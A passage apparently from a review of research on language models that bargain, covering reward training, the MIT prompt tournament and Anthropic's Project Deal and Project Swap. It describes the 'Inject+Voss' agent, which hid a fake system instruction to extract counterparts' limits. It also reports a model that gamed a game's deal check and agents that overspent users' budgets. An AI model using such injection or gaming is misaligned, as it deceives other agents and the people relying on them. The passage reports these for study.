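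This suggests that a large model's bargaining offers should stay readable as long as it trains against a counterpart that expects ordinary English. For instance, the buyer that Liu and colleagues trained against an untrained seller still wrote normal sentences. But none of these studies measures drift in bargaining messages across models of different sizes, so the evidence that large models drift less is indirect. Drift in the models' private reasoning is the greater concern, because readable reasoning showed that the cologne buyer had its true limit in view when it bluffed.

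## Training large language models to bargain by reward

A large language model already writes English, so its first attempts at a bargaining game usually include some deals that reward training can reinforce from the start.

Liao and colleagues tried the item-division game with two fluent, openly available models, Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 2 70B, but the models scored above zero too rarely to improve. Newer models reach deals more easily but tend to be too agreeable, so reward training mainly has to teach them restraint. Liu and colleagues found that without this training, models playing the buyer often give in within a few turns, reveal their limit or exceed their budget to get a deal.

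### Self-play with GPT-3.5

In 2024, Liao and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on their three versions of the item-division game: mixed (the original rules), cooperative (both players receive the combined score) and strictly competitive (one player's gain is the other's loss). For each version, they repeated these steps for up to ten rounds:

1. Two copies of the model play 500 games, which gives 1,000 records, one from each player's side.
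2. The researchers calculate the average score and keep the records that beat it.
3. The model trains to imitate the records they kept.

This is imitation learning from the model's own better games instead of human ones. The 2017 method also made the words in bad games less likely, whereas this one leaves those games out.

| Version | Average score | Games with a deal | Games with a Pareto-optimal deal |
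|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 0.4 → 5.8 | 6.8% → 96.4% | 2.2% → 46.0% |
| Cooperative | 0.7 → 12.1 | 6.8% → 91.0% | 5.8% → 89.6% |

The highest possible averages are 7.5 in the mixed version and 15 in the cooperative one. The gains look very large because the untrained model played poorly. It invented items, forgot its own item values and submitted proposals that conflicted with the conversation. Its average in the mixed game was 0.4, so any score above zero beat the average, and the first round of training kept records worth 1 point as readily as those worth 10.

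Dividing the average score by the deal rate gives about 6 points per deal in the mixed game, both before and after training, though the pre-training figure is rough because 0.4 is rounded. The copies had learned to complete deals but got little more from each one. Liao and colleagues also attribute the improvement to following the rules and keeping track of the items, with little sign of better tactics. Even after training, fewer than half of the mixed games ended in a Pareto-optimal deal.

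Another of their experiments supports this reading. They trained GPT-3.5 to imitate 300 successful human games from the 2017 data. It then averaged 5.3 against a copy of itself, close to the 5.8 that ten rounds of self-play had produced. Adding two rounds of self-play raised the average to 6.2.

Conversations in the mixed game became shorter and used fewer different words as training went on. The researchers suspect that long arguments often ended without a deal, so the selection step removed them. In the cooperative game, conversations became longer and the vocabulary did not shrink, perhaps because players gained by telling each other exactly how much they valued each item. The loss of variety therefore seems to depend on the objective rather than being an automatic result of self-play.

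Training also made the messages more accurate. GPT-4 checked them for false statements about the speaker's values, impossible proposals and proposals that contradicted what the players had agreed. The share of messages with any of these problems fell from 27% to 6% in the mixed game. The models could still have feigned interest, since a player can ask for an item it considers worthless without making a false statement.

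The strictly competitive version failed. Few games produced a positive score to learn from, so the researchers also kept games that ended in a deal with a score of zero. The model learned to submit the share its counterpart should receive instead of its own. When both copies of the model do this, their proposals still add up to the pool, and the game counts them as a deal. With the earlier pool of books, hats and a ball, for example, the players might agree that A gets the hats and the ball. If each then submits the other's share, A ends up with the books. The deal rate between copies rose, but the convention failed with anyone who filled in the proposal normally. It resembles the private codes of earlier agents, although the conversation could be entirely in ordinary English.

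### A buyer trained to get low prices

Liu and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 to bargain over prices as a buyer. The seller was the same model without this training, and it stayed fixed throughout. Software blocked any reply in which the seller went below its cost. Without that check, the buyer might have learned to trick the seller into taking a loss, which would have taught it little about bargaining. The products came from Amazon price records, and the researchers used 802 for training and kept 128 for testing. Each side could speak up to six times.

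The reward is the one given earlier for the price game, (budget − price) / |budget − cost| for a deal and 0 for no deal, with one addition. If the buyer offers more than its budget or breaks the required format, the negotiation ends at once with a reward of −1. For the cologne in the earlier example, with a budget of $56 and a cost of $23.24, the possible rewards include:

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
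| Deal at $30 | 0.79 |
| Deal at $50 | 0.18 |
| No deal | 0 |
| Buyer offers $57 | −1 |

Without the separate penalty, the $57 deal in the last row would score −0.03, which would hardly discourage a buyer from going slightly over budget.

The buyer negotiates for each product eight times, and the training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each attempt's reward with the average of the eight, as Wang and colleagues did in the item-division game. Suppose five attempts to buy the cologne end in a deal at $50, one ends in a deal at $30 and two end in no deal. The average reward is 0.21. The $30 deal is 0.58 above the average, so training makes the model much more likely to produce the words it used in that attempt. The model becomes less likely to produce the words it used in the failed attempts, which are 0.21 below the average, and in the $50 deals, which are 0.03 below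 it even though they earned a positive reward.

Each training step covered 64 products, or 512 negotiations. Over about 60 steps, the buyer's behaviour went through four phases:

- **Low opening offers (steps 0–12).** The untrained buyer opened close to its budget. It quickly learned to open much lower, and its share of the surplus rose.
- **Deadlock (steps 12–20).** Its opening offers became so low that the seller often refused to deal. The deal rate fell to its lowest point, conversations dragged on and the average reward stopped rising.
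- **Moderation (steps 20–30).** The buyer raised its opening offers slightly, and the deal rate recovered.
- **Renewed pressure (steps 30–60).** Opening offers fell again, but this time the deal rate held at around 90%. Conversations grew longer.

Changes in the buyer's average reward may explain why it became greedy before it became moderate. Before training, the average was close to zero, so a failed negotiation, which earned zero, was about as good as a typical one, and the buyer risked almost nothing by demanding more. Once the average reached 0.5, each failure was 0.5 below it, and training strongly discouraged failing.

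Liu and colleagues attribute the fourth phase to persuasion, because the buyer kept the seller talking while pressing for lower prices. But over roughly 30,000 negotiations with an unchanging seller, the buyer could also have learned how low that seller would go and how many refusals it took to reach that price. Longer conversations fit both explanations, but replaying the same sequence of offers with neutral messages would help distinguish them.

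The training had no penalty for moving away from the original model, so the fixed seller was the main safeguard against language drift.

### Results on new products

The researchers tested the buyer on the 128 remaining products, four times each, against the same seller. They gave other models the same test without training them.

| Buyer | Reward | Deal rate | Share of surplus in deals | Offers above budget |
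|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Qwen3 30B | 0.766 | 92.0% | 83.9% | 0.1% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 0.402 | 91.8% | 43.8% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.342 | 91.2% | 37.0% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3 235B, untrained | 0.112 | 79.3% | 16.8% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3 30B, untrained | 0.013 | 73.4% | 23.9% | 10.4% |

The trained buyer and GPT-5.4, a model OpenAI has since replaced, closed almost the same share of deals, and the whole difference between them is in the prices. Standard errors are about 0.01 and 0.02, so chance does not plausibly explain a gap of 0.36.

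The comparison favours the trained buyer, however, because it had practised against this seller and GPT-5.4 had not. The test used new products but kept the seller from training, just as the first test of the 2017 agents kept their training counterpart. The result shows that a 30-billion-parameter model can learn to beat a given seller, but not that it negotiates better in general than GPT-5.4.

The untrained version's score of 0.013 also understates how well it bargained. Its deal rate multiplied by its share of the surplus is about 0.18. Offers above budget account for about 0.10 of the gap between these two figures, and other broken rules presumably account for the rest. Learning to obey the rules would therefore have been enough to raise the buyer's score to about 0.18. The further rise to 0.77 came from more deals and, above all, better prices.

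Size made less difference than training. The untrained Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters scored 0.112, far below the trained model an eighth its size.

### When reward reversed the gains from imitation

Bergemann and colleagues used a similar method but got a very different result. They trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters to act as both buyer and seller. The models first imitated negotiations that another language model, DeepSeek-R1, had conducted with itself. They then trained by reward against GPT-4.1, which stayed fixed.

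The table covers negotiations with GPT-4.1 in which a profitable deal was possible. Each cell gives the figures before training, after imitation and after reward training. The last column is the product of the other two, the measure Bergemann and colleagues use to rank untrained models elsewhere in their paper.

| Agent | Deal rate | Share of surplus in deals | Share with failures as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
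| 14B seller | 97% → 49% → 99% | 39% → 58% → 40% | 38% → 29% → 40% |
| 14B buyer | 97% → 72% → 96% | 23% → 45% → 22% | 23% → 32% → 21% |
| 8B seller | 80% → 70% → 78% | 33% → 61% → 32% | 26% → 43% → 25% |
| 8B buyer | 70% → 86% → 70% | 22% → 41% → 20% | 16% → 35% → 14% |

Imitation raised every agent's share of the surplus, nearly doubling it in most cases, but three of the four agents then closed fewer deals. Reward training restored those three agents' deal rates but erased their gains in share. The fourth agent, the 8B buyer, had been so weak that imitation also helped it close more deals, and reward training then reversed both gains.

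This reverses the 2017 pattern, in which imitation produced a soft bargainer and training by reward produced a stubborn one. The imitation stages differed partly because Lewis and colleagues' network copied conversations in which people usually agreed, while the Qwen3 models copied a stronger language model that held out for good terms.

Imitation also made the buyers more consistent across budgets. Before training, the 8B buyer captured 12% of the surplus when its budget was in the lowest fifth and 37% when it was in the highest. After imitation, the figures were 38% and 41%, and after reward training they were 12% and 29%. A buyer with a small budget usually has less surplus, so it gives up a larger share of it when it concedes early.

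### How the rewards differ

Bergemann and colleagues attribute the reversal to their reward, which has a maximum of 2.5 points. The agent can earn up to 1 point for its share of the surplus and up to 0.5 points each for writing offers in a readable format, issuing commands that run without errors and making consistent offers.

Bergemann and colleagues argue that their reward encourages agents to close deals, since accepting might earn something and never lowers the reward. An agent gets nothing for surplus whether it walks away or accepts a losing deal, and the losing deal carries no further penalty. Liu and colleagues' buyer, by contrast, could lose up to a full point by accepting one.

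The 8B seller's mistakes support this. When no deal could be profitable for both sides, it agreed to a losing deal with GPT-4.1 in 4% of cases before training, 0.5% after imitation and 4% again after reward training. The 14B seller almost never made this mistake at any stage.

But a bias towards closing deals doesn't fully explain these results. The last column of the table shows the average surplus part of the reward, which is the deal rate multiplied by the share of the surplus. Reward training lowered this figure for three of the four agents. For the 8B buyer it fell from 35% to 14%, and a bias towards closing deals can't explain that because the buyer also closed fewer deals.

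The consistency part of the reward may have contributed. An agent loses 0.25 points if it accepts a deal worse than one it rejected earlier, and another 0.25 if it makes an offer worse than one the other side has already turned down. An agent that holds out may later have to do one of these things, and lose as many points as a quarter of the surplus is worth, while one that accepts the first tolerable offer avoids both penalties. Training separate agents with and without this part of the reward would test the idea. However, the penalties would not explain why all four agents ended within about two percentage points of where they had started.

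In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) trained four sellers from Google's Gemma 4 family on contracts with seven to ten terms to settle. A deal scores from 0, for the seller's worst possible contract, to 1, for its best.

| Outcome | Liu and colleagues | Bergemann and colleagues | Tabacof and Joglekar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good deal | Share of surplus | Share of surplus, plus up to 1.5 | Value of the contract, 0 to 1 |
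| No deal | 0 | 0, plus up to 1.5 | −0.3 |
| Losing or worst deal | As low as −1 | 0, plus up to 1.5 | 0 |

The table omits Tabacof and Joglekar's small deductions for badly formatted replies and long negotiations. Their reward favours agreement more strongly than the other two, because even the worst contract scores higher than no deal. Yet three of the four sellers clearly improved on their untrained versions, so an agent that gets no credit for walking away does not necessarily concede too much. The models, games and counterparts all differ, though, so the comparison doesn't show which part of Bergemann and colleagues' design caused the reversal.

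### Opening offers, model size and the speed of training

The Gemma sellers also learned to make demands early. Untrained sellers named specific terms in their first message in 0.4% to 26% of negotiations. After training with larger updates, the 12-billion-parameter seller did so in 77% and the 31-billion-parameter seller in nearly all, usually proposing six or more terms at once. If the buyer had accepted these openings unchanged, the sellers would have scored about 0.75. The final deals were worth about 0.13 less, so the sellers kept most of what they first asked for. Liu and colleagues' buyer similarly learned to open low. Both results fit the well-known tendency of final prices to follow the first offer, but neither experiment shows that the opening caused the gain.

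The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, affected the results as much as the reward did. Tabacof and Joglekar measured scores with buyers that had not taken part in training. With the same learning rate for every model, the gain in score was 0.001 for the smallest seller, at 2.3 billion parameters, and 0.078 for the largest. When they tripled the rate, the gain for the 4.5-billion-parameter seller rose from 0.023 to 0.089, even though it trained for about half as many steps. Someone who had tried only the lower rate might have concluded that small models can't learn to bargain. Each result comes from a single training run, so the exact differences are uncertain.

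Larger updates also made the language more repetitive. At the tripled rate, 30% of the largest seller's messages began with the same three words, compared with 14% after longer training at the lower rate. When the researchers raised the rate to ten times the original for the smallest model, fragments of its machine-readable offers appeared in 92% of the messages buyers saw, but the model's score still improved. The reward penalised replies the software could not read, but did not penalise stray code in an otherwise valid message.

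### Training on conversations that people preferred

A price-based reward misses some of what a buyer cares about, such as getting the right product. Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, introduced AgoraBench, a set of nine simulated markets that include monopolies, payment by instalments and sellers with a bad reputation. They scored buyers with a formula called MERIT:

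1.01 × (share of surplus) + 0.88 × (share of the possible discount) + 1.10 × (similarity to the desired product)

The possible discount is the gap between the seller's first price and its cost. The similarity is close to 1 when the buyer gets what it wanted. The researchers chose the weights to match the judgements of 180 people, who picked the better negotiation in each pair.

Suppose the seller's cost is $30, its first price is $60 and the buyer's budget is $50. Under MERIT, buying the desired product for $40 scores 1.01 × 0.5 + 0.88 × 0.67 + 1.10, or about 2.2. Paying the full $50 scores 1.4, but Liu and colleagues' reward would give that deal 0. Training on MERIT would therefore give an agent a much stronger incentive to close a deal at a poor price.

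Oh and colleagues trained gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model with about 20 billion parameters, by having it imitate the negotiations that people had preferred, not by using the formula as a reward. They also tested an untrained version that received the formula in its instructions. All three buyers below faced DeepSeek-V3.2, a seller absent from the training data.

| Buyer | One product: score (deals) | Several products: score (deals) |
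|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1.325 (89.3%) | 0.986 (65.3%) |
| Formula in the instructions | 1.413 (91.3%) | 1.410 (86.6%) |
| Trained on preferred negotiations | 1.332 (89.6%) | 1.459 (93.1%) |

Training made almost no difference with one product but a large difference with several, perhaps because all the training conversations came from markets with several products. Most of the gain came from closing more deals. The average score per deal rose only from about 1.51 to 1.57, assuming failed negotiations count as zero, as the very low scores of methods with few deals suggest.

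With several products, the instructions alone achieved most of the improvement that training did, and with one product they did better than training. Buyers given the formula began to estimate the seller's cost from its concessions and to calculate what each price would be worth. For a model that already reasons in words, explaining the objective can be a simpler alternative to training and a useful baseline for judging what training adds.

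## Language models bargaining with one another

Liu and colleagues trained their buyer on roughly 30,000 negotiations. Someone who wants an agent to sell a bicycle will usually give an existing model plain-language instructions instead of training one. Researchers test these instructed agents by having them negotiate with each other.

### How the tests work

A program gives each agent its prompt, then passes messages between the two until they agree, one walks away or they run out of turns. Because no human participants are needed, researchers can run many negotiations. Zhu and colleagues, for example, ran more than 25,000 between models for PieArena.

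The result of a negotiation depends partly on things other than skill, such as who makes the first offer, so a fair test has each agent play each part. *Who Should Know What?* ran every price negotiation twice, once with the seller starting and once with the buyer.

The choice of opponent affects what a score means. When two copies of one model haggle over a price, one copy's gain is the other's loss, so the test can measure how often they agree and how evenly they divide the surplus, but not whether the model is a strong bargainer. A test between different agents shows which of them gets more, but the result applies only to that set of opponents. An agent that does well by exploiting gullible opponents would drop in the ranking if the organisers removed them.

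### A tournament of prompts

In February 2025, researchers at MIT invited people to write prompts for negotiation agents and entered the agents in a round-robin tournament, in which every agent negotiates with every other. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) analyses the resulting 180,098 negotiations. The 278 entrants came from more than 40 countries and submitted 451 agents over the preliminary and final rounds. All the agents ran on the same language model, so any lasting difference between them came from their prompts.

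Entrants practised on the sale of a used lamp, then saw how their agents handled a negotiation they had not prepared for, over a table. In the final round the agents haggled over a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. The contract and the job offer each involved several issues, so both sides could gain by conceding on whatever mattered less to them. The organisers scored each agent on the value it got for itself, the total value for both sides, the impression it left on its counterpart and the number of turns it took.

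The counterpart's impression came from a language model, since no people took part in the talks. In a separate check, its ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.576, so they are a rough guide to how a person would have felt.

Vaccaro and colleagues wanted to know whether an agent's manner affected its results. They had GPT-4.5 read each prompt and rate it from 0 to 100 on two qualities. Warmth meant being friendly and sympathetic and showing an understanding of the other side's needs. Dominance meant being firm and assertive and pressing one's own needs. A prompt can ask for both. One of the researchers rated some of the prompts independently as a check. They then fitted the equation

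outcome = β₀ + β₁ × warmth + β₂ × dominance + error

where β₁ is the difference in outcome that goes with one more point of warmth, among agents that are equally dominant. To predict whether the agents reached a deal at all, they used a version of the equation suited to yes-or-no outcomes.

When the averages included failed negotiations, warm agents did better than cold ones on every measure of value. They got more for themselves, created more joint value and left a better impression. But in completed deals, warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones in the rental and job negotiations. Their overall advantage came from reaching agreement more often.

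Dominant agents, by contrast, claimed more value in price negotiations, both overall and among completed deals. Vaccaro and colleagues also conclude that dominance increases the risk of impasse, but the evidence is less direct. Dominant agents had longer conversations, and longer conversations more often ended without a deal. Conversations that are going badly tend to run longer anyway, so length may be a result of impasse rather than a cause. The same problem affects their finding that negotiations with more expressions of gratitude more often succeeded, since agents are more likely to say thank you when a deal is near.

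MIT Sloan's press release, *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), presented the results as evidence against ruthlessness. Its example was an agent called "The Art of the Deal", whose prompt told it to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. Other agents often walked away from it, so it struggled to claim value. But the release's successful example, "Therapist 2.0", also had instructions to press for its own gain. It was told to build rapport above all else, and then to use what it learned to "get every drop of value" from the deal. Vaccaro and colleagues found no sign that warmth and dominance interfere with each other, so entrants had no reason to choose between them.

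The 180,098 negotiations also provide less evidence about warmth than their number suggests. Each agent used the same prompt in hundreds of them, so the comparison rests on a few hundred prompts. Warmth was not assigned at random, and people who asked for empathy may have written better prompts in other ways. Rerunning the tournament with a few warm sentences added to a randomly chosen half of the prompts would separate the effect of warmth from that of prompt quality.

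Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, told Walsh in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may also matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may keep negotiating however rudely the other behaves.

### Tactics that exploit or suit a machine

The agent that claimed the most value in an early analysis of the tournament, "Inject+Voss", used prompt injection, an attack in which one party hides commands in text that a model will read. It sent its counterpart a message that looked like an instruction from the system running the negotiation. In the message, it asked for three offers, from an opening bid to a best and final one, and promised that the answers "will not be visible to me, so be as honest as possible". Language models follow instructions, and many of its counterparts complied, though the trick would probably fail on a person.

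Inject+Voss then had a rough estimate of how far the other side would go. It answered any worse offer with "how am I supposed to do that?", a line from the negotiation coach Chris Voss. Vaccaro and colleagues place it in the bottom 4% for the impression it left on counterparts, which hurt its overall position because the organisers' ranking rewarded good impressions as well as value. A seller making a single sale to a stranger might not care about the impression they leave.

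The overall winner, "NegoMate", relied on preparation. Its prompt told the model to work through its role, priorities and walk-away point, and the other side's likely interests, before making an offer. Asking a model to write out intermediate steps is called chain-of-thought prompting. The prompt also contained safeguards to stop counterparts from extracting the plan. In the same early analysis, which covered about 120,000 negotiations, NegoMate reached agreement 81% of the time. It ranked in the 99th percentile for joint value and the 93rd for the value it gained for itself.

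Human negotiators already know these ways of preparing, but MIT Sloan points out that NegoMate used them before each of nearly 400 negotiations. It is hard to know how much each part of the prompt contributed, because the winner combined careful preparation with protection against attack, and some agents in the competition did attack. Many newer models reason before they reply without being told to, so a prompt that asks for reasoning probably gives less of an advantage than it did in early 2025.

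### What a stronger model is worth

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let Claude agents buy and sell their real belongings for a week in December 2025. Claude briefly interviewed each employee about what they wanted to sell or buy, at what prices and in what style, and the answers became their agent's prompt. Each employee received a $100 budget. The agents posted listings on the workplace chat system Slack, haggled and closed deals without checking with the employees.

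Anthropic ran four copies of this market in parallel, with the same people and the same goods. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each person's agent had a 50% chance of running on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. One of the all-Opus markets was real, meaning that the owners exchanged the goods after the agents had made their deals. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The participants did not know which market was real until they had answered a survey about all four.

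Because the models were assigned randomly, Anthropic could compare results for the same person, or the same object, under both. People completed about two more deals when Opus represented them than when Haiku did. For items that sold in at least two of the markets, Opus sellers got $2.68 more than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. The average item sold for about $20, so each difference is around an eighth of the price. Individual cases varied much more. A broken folding bicycle sold to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku represented the owner and $65 when Opus did.

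Anthropic also reports that Haiku buyers paid Opus sellers $24.18 on average, compared with $18.63 when both sides used Opus. This $5.55 gap is more than twice the $2.45 estimated for identical items, but the two groups of deals involved different objects, which may explain part of the gap.

The price differences only move money between colleagues, but the extra deals presumably benefit both people, since both agreed to the trade. If everyone switched to Opus, the price advantage would disappear, while some of the gain from extra deals would remain.

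An earlier study from Stanford University and its collaborators also found that weaker agents lose money. *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025), a summary from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reports that a weaker agent costs buyers about 2% of the price and sellers up to 14% of their profit. These figures are closer than they look because profit is only part of the price. If a shop buys something for $80 and would sell it for $100, a price cut of $2.80 removes 14% of its $20 profit but saves the buyer only 2.8% of the price.

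The Stanford study also found agents that ignored their users' limits. One buyer hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone that typically cost $1,000. The agent negotiated a discount and paid $900. It may have focused on getting below the list price and lost track of the budget.

Newer models make this mistake less often. GPT-5.4 did not exceed its budget in Liu and colleagues' test. In *Who Should Know What?*, however, Claude Sonnet 5 still tried to accept a deal worse for it than no deal in 8.9% of negotiations where it was given only its own value, though it never did so when given both sides' values. Software that blocks excessive offers is therefore a safer way to enforce a user's limit than a prompt.

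### Whether the owners noticed

In Project Deal, people whose agents ran on Haiku got worse deals than people whose agents ran on Opus, but the two groups rated their deals about equally fair. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents averaged 4.06. Opus users were slightly more satisfied, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

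Anthropic also asked people to rank what they had bought and sold in each market. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result. If people had no preference, a split at least that uneven would occur about a third of the time. People may have noticed a slight disadvantage with Haiku, but the survey is strong enough to conclude that it was not obvious to them.

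It is unsurprising that the participants missed a difference of $2.50 on a second-hand item, especially one with no standard price. They missed it even though they saw the results of all four markets side by side, whereas an ordinary customer sees only one.

### Instructions against models

Some participants in Project Deal asked for a friendly agent, while others told theirs to negotiate hard and start low. Anthropic found that aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold, how much sellers received or how much buyers paid. Aggressive sellers did get about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. That difference was no longer significant once the analysis accounted for the higher asking prices.

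This is weaker evidence than the comparison of models. Anthropic assigned the models at random, but people chose their own instructions, and those who asked for aggression may have owned more expensive things. With so few participants, the analysis could also miss a modest effect.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), the book-trading experiment, addressed the same question with more control. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and told Claude briefly what they liked to read. Each person also ranked ten books, which gave the researchers a measure of what the agent should have tried to get.

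The researchers then replayed all the trading dozens of times with different models and instructions. Again, the model affected an agent's results more than the instructions did. The researchers set the instructions in these replays, so the personalities and possessions of the people who wanted a tough agent can't explain the result. The replays also remove much of the luck in a single market, where one early trade can change what is left for everyone else.

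Agents in Project Swap also had limited knowledge of their owners' tastes. After a five-minute chat, an agent correctly predicted 61% of the time which of two books its owner would prefer. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for so short a conversation, but random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The company concludes that the market fell short mainly because agents knew too little about their owners, not because they traded badly. Project Deal had an example of the same problem, when an agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had.

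The Anthropic results seem to contradict the MIT tournament, where prompts made a large difference. Part of the explanation is that every MIT agent ran on the same model, so the tournament could not compare the effect of a prompt with the effect of a better model. The prompts also differed in kind. Anthropic's told Claude to be friendly or to drive a hard bargain, which mostly changes its tone and opening offer, while NegoMate's laid out a procedure and Inject+Voss's contained an attack. A detailed procedure probably helps more than an instruction about attitude, and either probably helps less with a model that already plans well. Nobody has yet tested this directly by entering prompts like NegoMate's in a contest between strong and weak models.

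### When agents know each other's values

The agents in most of these tests had to guess what the other side wanted. *Who Should Know What?* (November 2026) tested ten models, each against a copy of itself, and varied only what the agents knew. At the lowest level, an agent knew only its own values. At the middle level, it received a rough hint, such as which of two goods the other side preferred. At the highest level, it saw the other side's exact values.

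In one of their games, two agents trade goods they already own. The researchers print three conversations between Claude Sonnet 5 agents in the same market. The agents realised 50% of the possible gains when they knew only their own values, 100% with the hint and 75% with full information. To illustrate with made-up numbers that fit these results, suppose A starts with the X and values each unit of X at 1 and each unit of Y at 3, while B starts with the Y and values each unit of X at 3 and each unit of Y at 1.

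| Knowledge | Exchange | A's gain | B's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own values only | 1 X for 1 Y | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Hint | 2 X for 2 Y | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Exact values | 1 X for 2 Y | 5 | 1 | 6 |

The hint was enough for the agents to find the best trade. With exact values, A could identify a much worse trade that still left B with a gain. This trade raised A's gain by 1 and lowered B's by 3.

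The researchers call an offer extractive if, compared with the previous offer, it raises the proposer's gain but lowers the total gain. In markets that gave the second agent more room for extractive offers, GPT-6 Sol made 0.63 extractive counter-offers per negotiation with the hint and 1.50 with exact values. The second agent's gain rose by 11 percentage points and the first agent's fell by 22.5. Across all the markets in this game, exact values reduced GPT-6 Sol's total gains from 97.7% of the maximum to 90.8%.

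Weaker traders benefited from the same information. Claude Sonnet 5's gains rose from 72.1% to 85.6%, despite the printed example, and GPT-6 Luna's rose from 68.9% to 79.0%. A model that already finds the good trades with a hint has little to learn from exact values except how hard it can bargain. Results from more complicated markets fit this explanation. With ten goods instead of two, a hint was no longer enough, and nine of the ten models did better with exact values.

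Conversation can replace some of the missing information. When GPT-5.1 agents knew only their own values, allowing twelve messages instead of two raised their gains by 30.6 percentage points. When they also knew the other side's exact values from the start, the longer conversation added only 2.8 points.

Knowing the exact values and costs reduced the gains from trade most in an auction with three buyers and three sellers, where everyone named one price and could not revise it. Suppose a buyer values an item at $80, the seller's cost is $40 and both know this. The buyer bids $45 because the seller would still profit, and the seller asks for $75 because the buyer would too. The bid is below the asking price, so they miss a trade worth $40 between them. Claude Opus 5.5 agents realised 94.6% of the possible gains when they knew only how the buyers and sellers ranked, and 64.1% when they knew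 the exact figures. Grok 4.7 fell from 97.4% to 62.1%.

These auction results also held when different models met. Average gains were lower under full information for all six pairings the researchers tried. In trade and bargaining, the effect depended on which models were paired. The researchers chose markets to bring out particular features, so the effects may differ in size in ordinary commerce.

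### Different scores for different purposes

The experiments in this section are hard to rank against each other because they measure different things.

| Test | What varies | What the researchers score |
|---|---|---|
| MIT competition | Prompt | Own value, joint value, counterpart's impression, number of turns |
| Project Deal | Model | Number of deals, price of the same item, owners' ratings |
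| Project Swap | Model and instructions | Trading results, owners' book rankings |
| Stanford study | Model | Price, profit, breaches of budget |
| *Who Should Know What?* | Information | Share of possible gains, evenness of the split |

Project Deal has the most realistic goods, but the share of the surplus an agent captured can't be measured. That would require knowing the lowest price the seller would accept and the highest price the buyer would pay, and the prices people name in an interview may be only what they hope for. In the laboratory games, researchers know these limits exactly because they set them.

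The scores also serve different people. A user mainly cares about their own share, while the operator of a marketplace may care about total gains or about an even split. *Who Should Know What?* scores price negotiations by evenness, using a rescaled version of Nash's product:

W = 4(v − p)(p − c) / (v − c)²

Here v is the item's value to the buyer, c is the seller's cost and p is the price. An equal split scores 1, and a failed negotiation scores 0. With the earlier budget of $50 and cost of $30, a price of $40 scores 1, a price of $35 scores 0.75 and a price of $31 scores 0.19, although $31 is the best of the three for the buyer.

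### Why a high deal rate can hide poor terms

An agent can always raise its deal rate by accepting worse offers. A test that counted only agreements would have recorded a success for the Stanford buyer that paid $900 for a phone.

Two models in *Who Should Know What?* illustrate how information about the other side can have the same effect. The first figure in each cell is for agents that knew only that a profitable price existed, and the second is for agents that knew both sides' exact limits. Failures count as zero in the last column.

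| Model and message limit | Deal rate | Evenness, deals only | Evenness, all talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, four messages | 70% → 93% | 0.84 → 0.24 | 0.59 → 0.22 |
| Grok 4.7, six messages | 80% → 100% | 0.89 → 0.17 | 0.71 → 0.17 |

If every deal had the same split, a score of 0.84 would mean a 70–30 split of the surplus, and a score of 0.24 would mean 94–6. Each deal rate comes from 30 negotiations, so GPT-5.1's rise is from 21 deals to 28. The sample is small, but the change in the terms is too large to dismiss.

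The cause is easiest to see when one side makes a single offer and the other can only accept or refuse. Suppose the buyer values the item at $50 and knows only that the seller's cost is equally likely to be anything from $20 to $50. An offer of p succeeds with probability (p − 20)/30 and, if accepted, gains the buyer 50 − p. The buyer's expected gain, the product of the two, is largest at p = $35, which the seller accepts half the time. A seller with a cost of $30 would make $5, a quarter of the surplus. If the buyer knows that the cost is $30, it can offer $31, and the seller still gains by accepting. Knowing the cost raises the deal rate from 50% to 100% and cuts this seller's profit from $5 to $1.

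GPT-5.1 came close to this in the version with one offer and one reply. When the buyer made the offer, the seller's average share of the surplus in completed deals fell from 27.4% without exact information to 0.4% with it. When the seller made the offer, its share rose from 68.8% to 97.3%. The buyer's ignorance of the seller's cost had caused some negotiations to fail, but it had also left the seller with a larger share of the surplus when the buyer made the offer.

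For most models, longer conversations usually made the splits more even. In negotiations of up to six messages, an agent can only accept or refuse in the sixth, so any offer in the fifth is the final offer. GPT-5.1 agents with exact information made a final offer in the fifth message in 17 of 30 negotiations, and in 13 of those the agent demanded more than it had in its previous offer. Without exact information, they did so in 5 negotiations and raised their demand in 2 of them.

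A low deal rate does not indicate good terms either. When the surplus was small, exact information led to more even results overall in every tested pairing of different models, partly because agents that had to guess could easily miss the narrow range of prices that suited both sides.

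## Language models bargaining with people

Researchers compare language models with human negotiators in two ways. In a direct contest, a person negotiates with a model. In a parallel comparison, people negotiate with people, models negotiate with models, and the researchers compare the two sets of results.

The two designs can produce different results. Suppose a model always gives way at the first objection. Two copies of it haggling over a $20 surplus might settle near the middle, as two people often do. A person who negotiated with that model directly could take nearly all of the $20.

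### Students against GPT-5

For PieArena, Zhu and colleagues recruited students at the end of negotiation courses at an American business school. The invitation described the exercise as a negotiation with an AI partner, so the students, unlike the people in the 2017 trial, knew they faced a machine. Each student negotiated with GPT-5, and the two sides had up to six rounds of free-form messages to reach an agreement.

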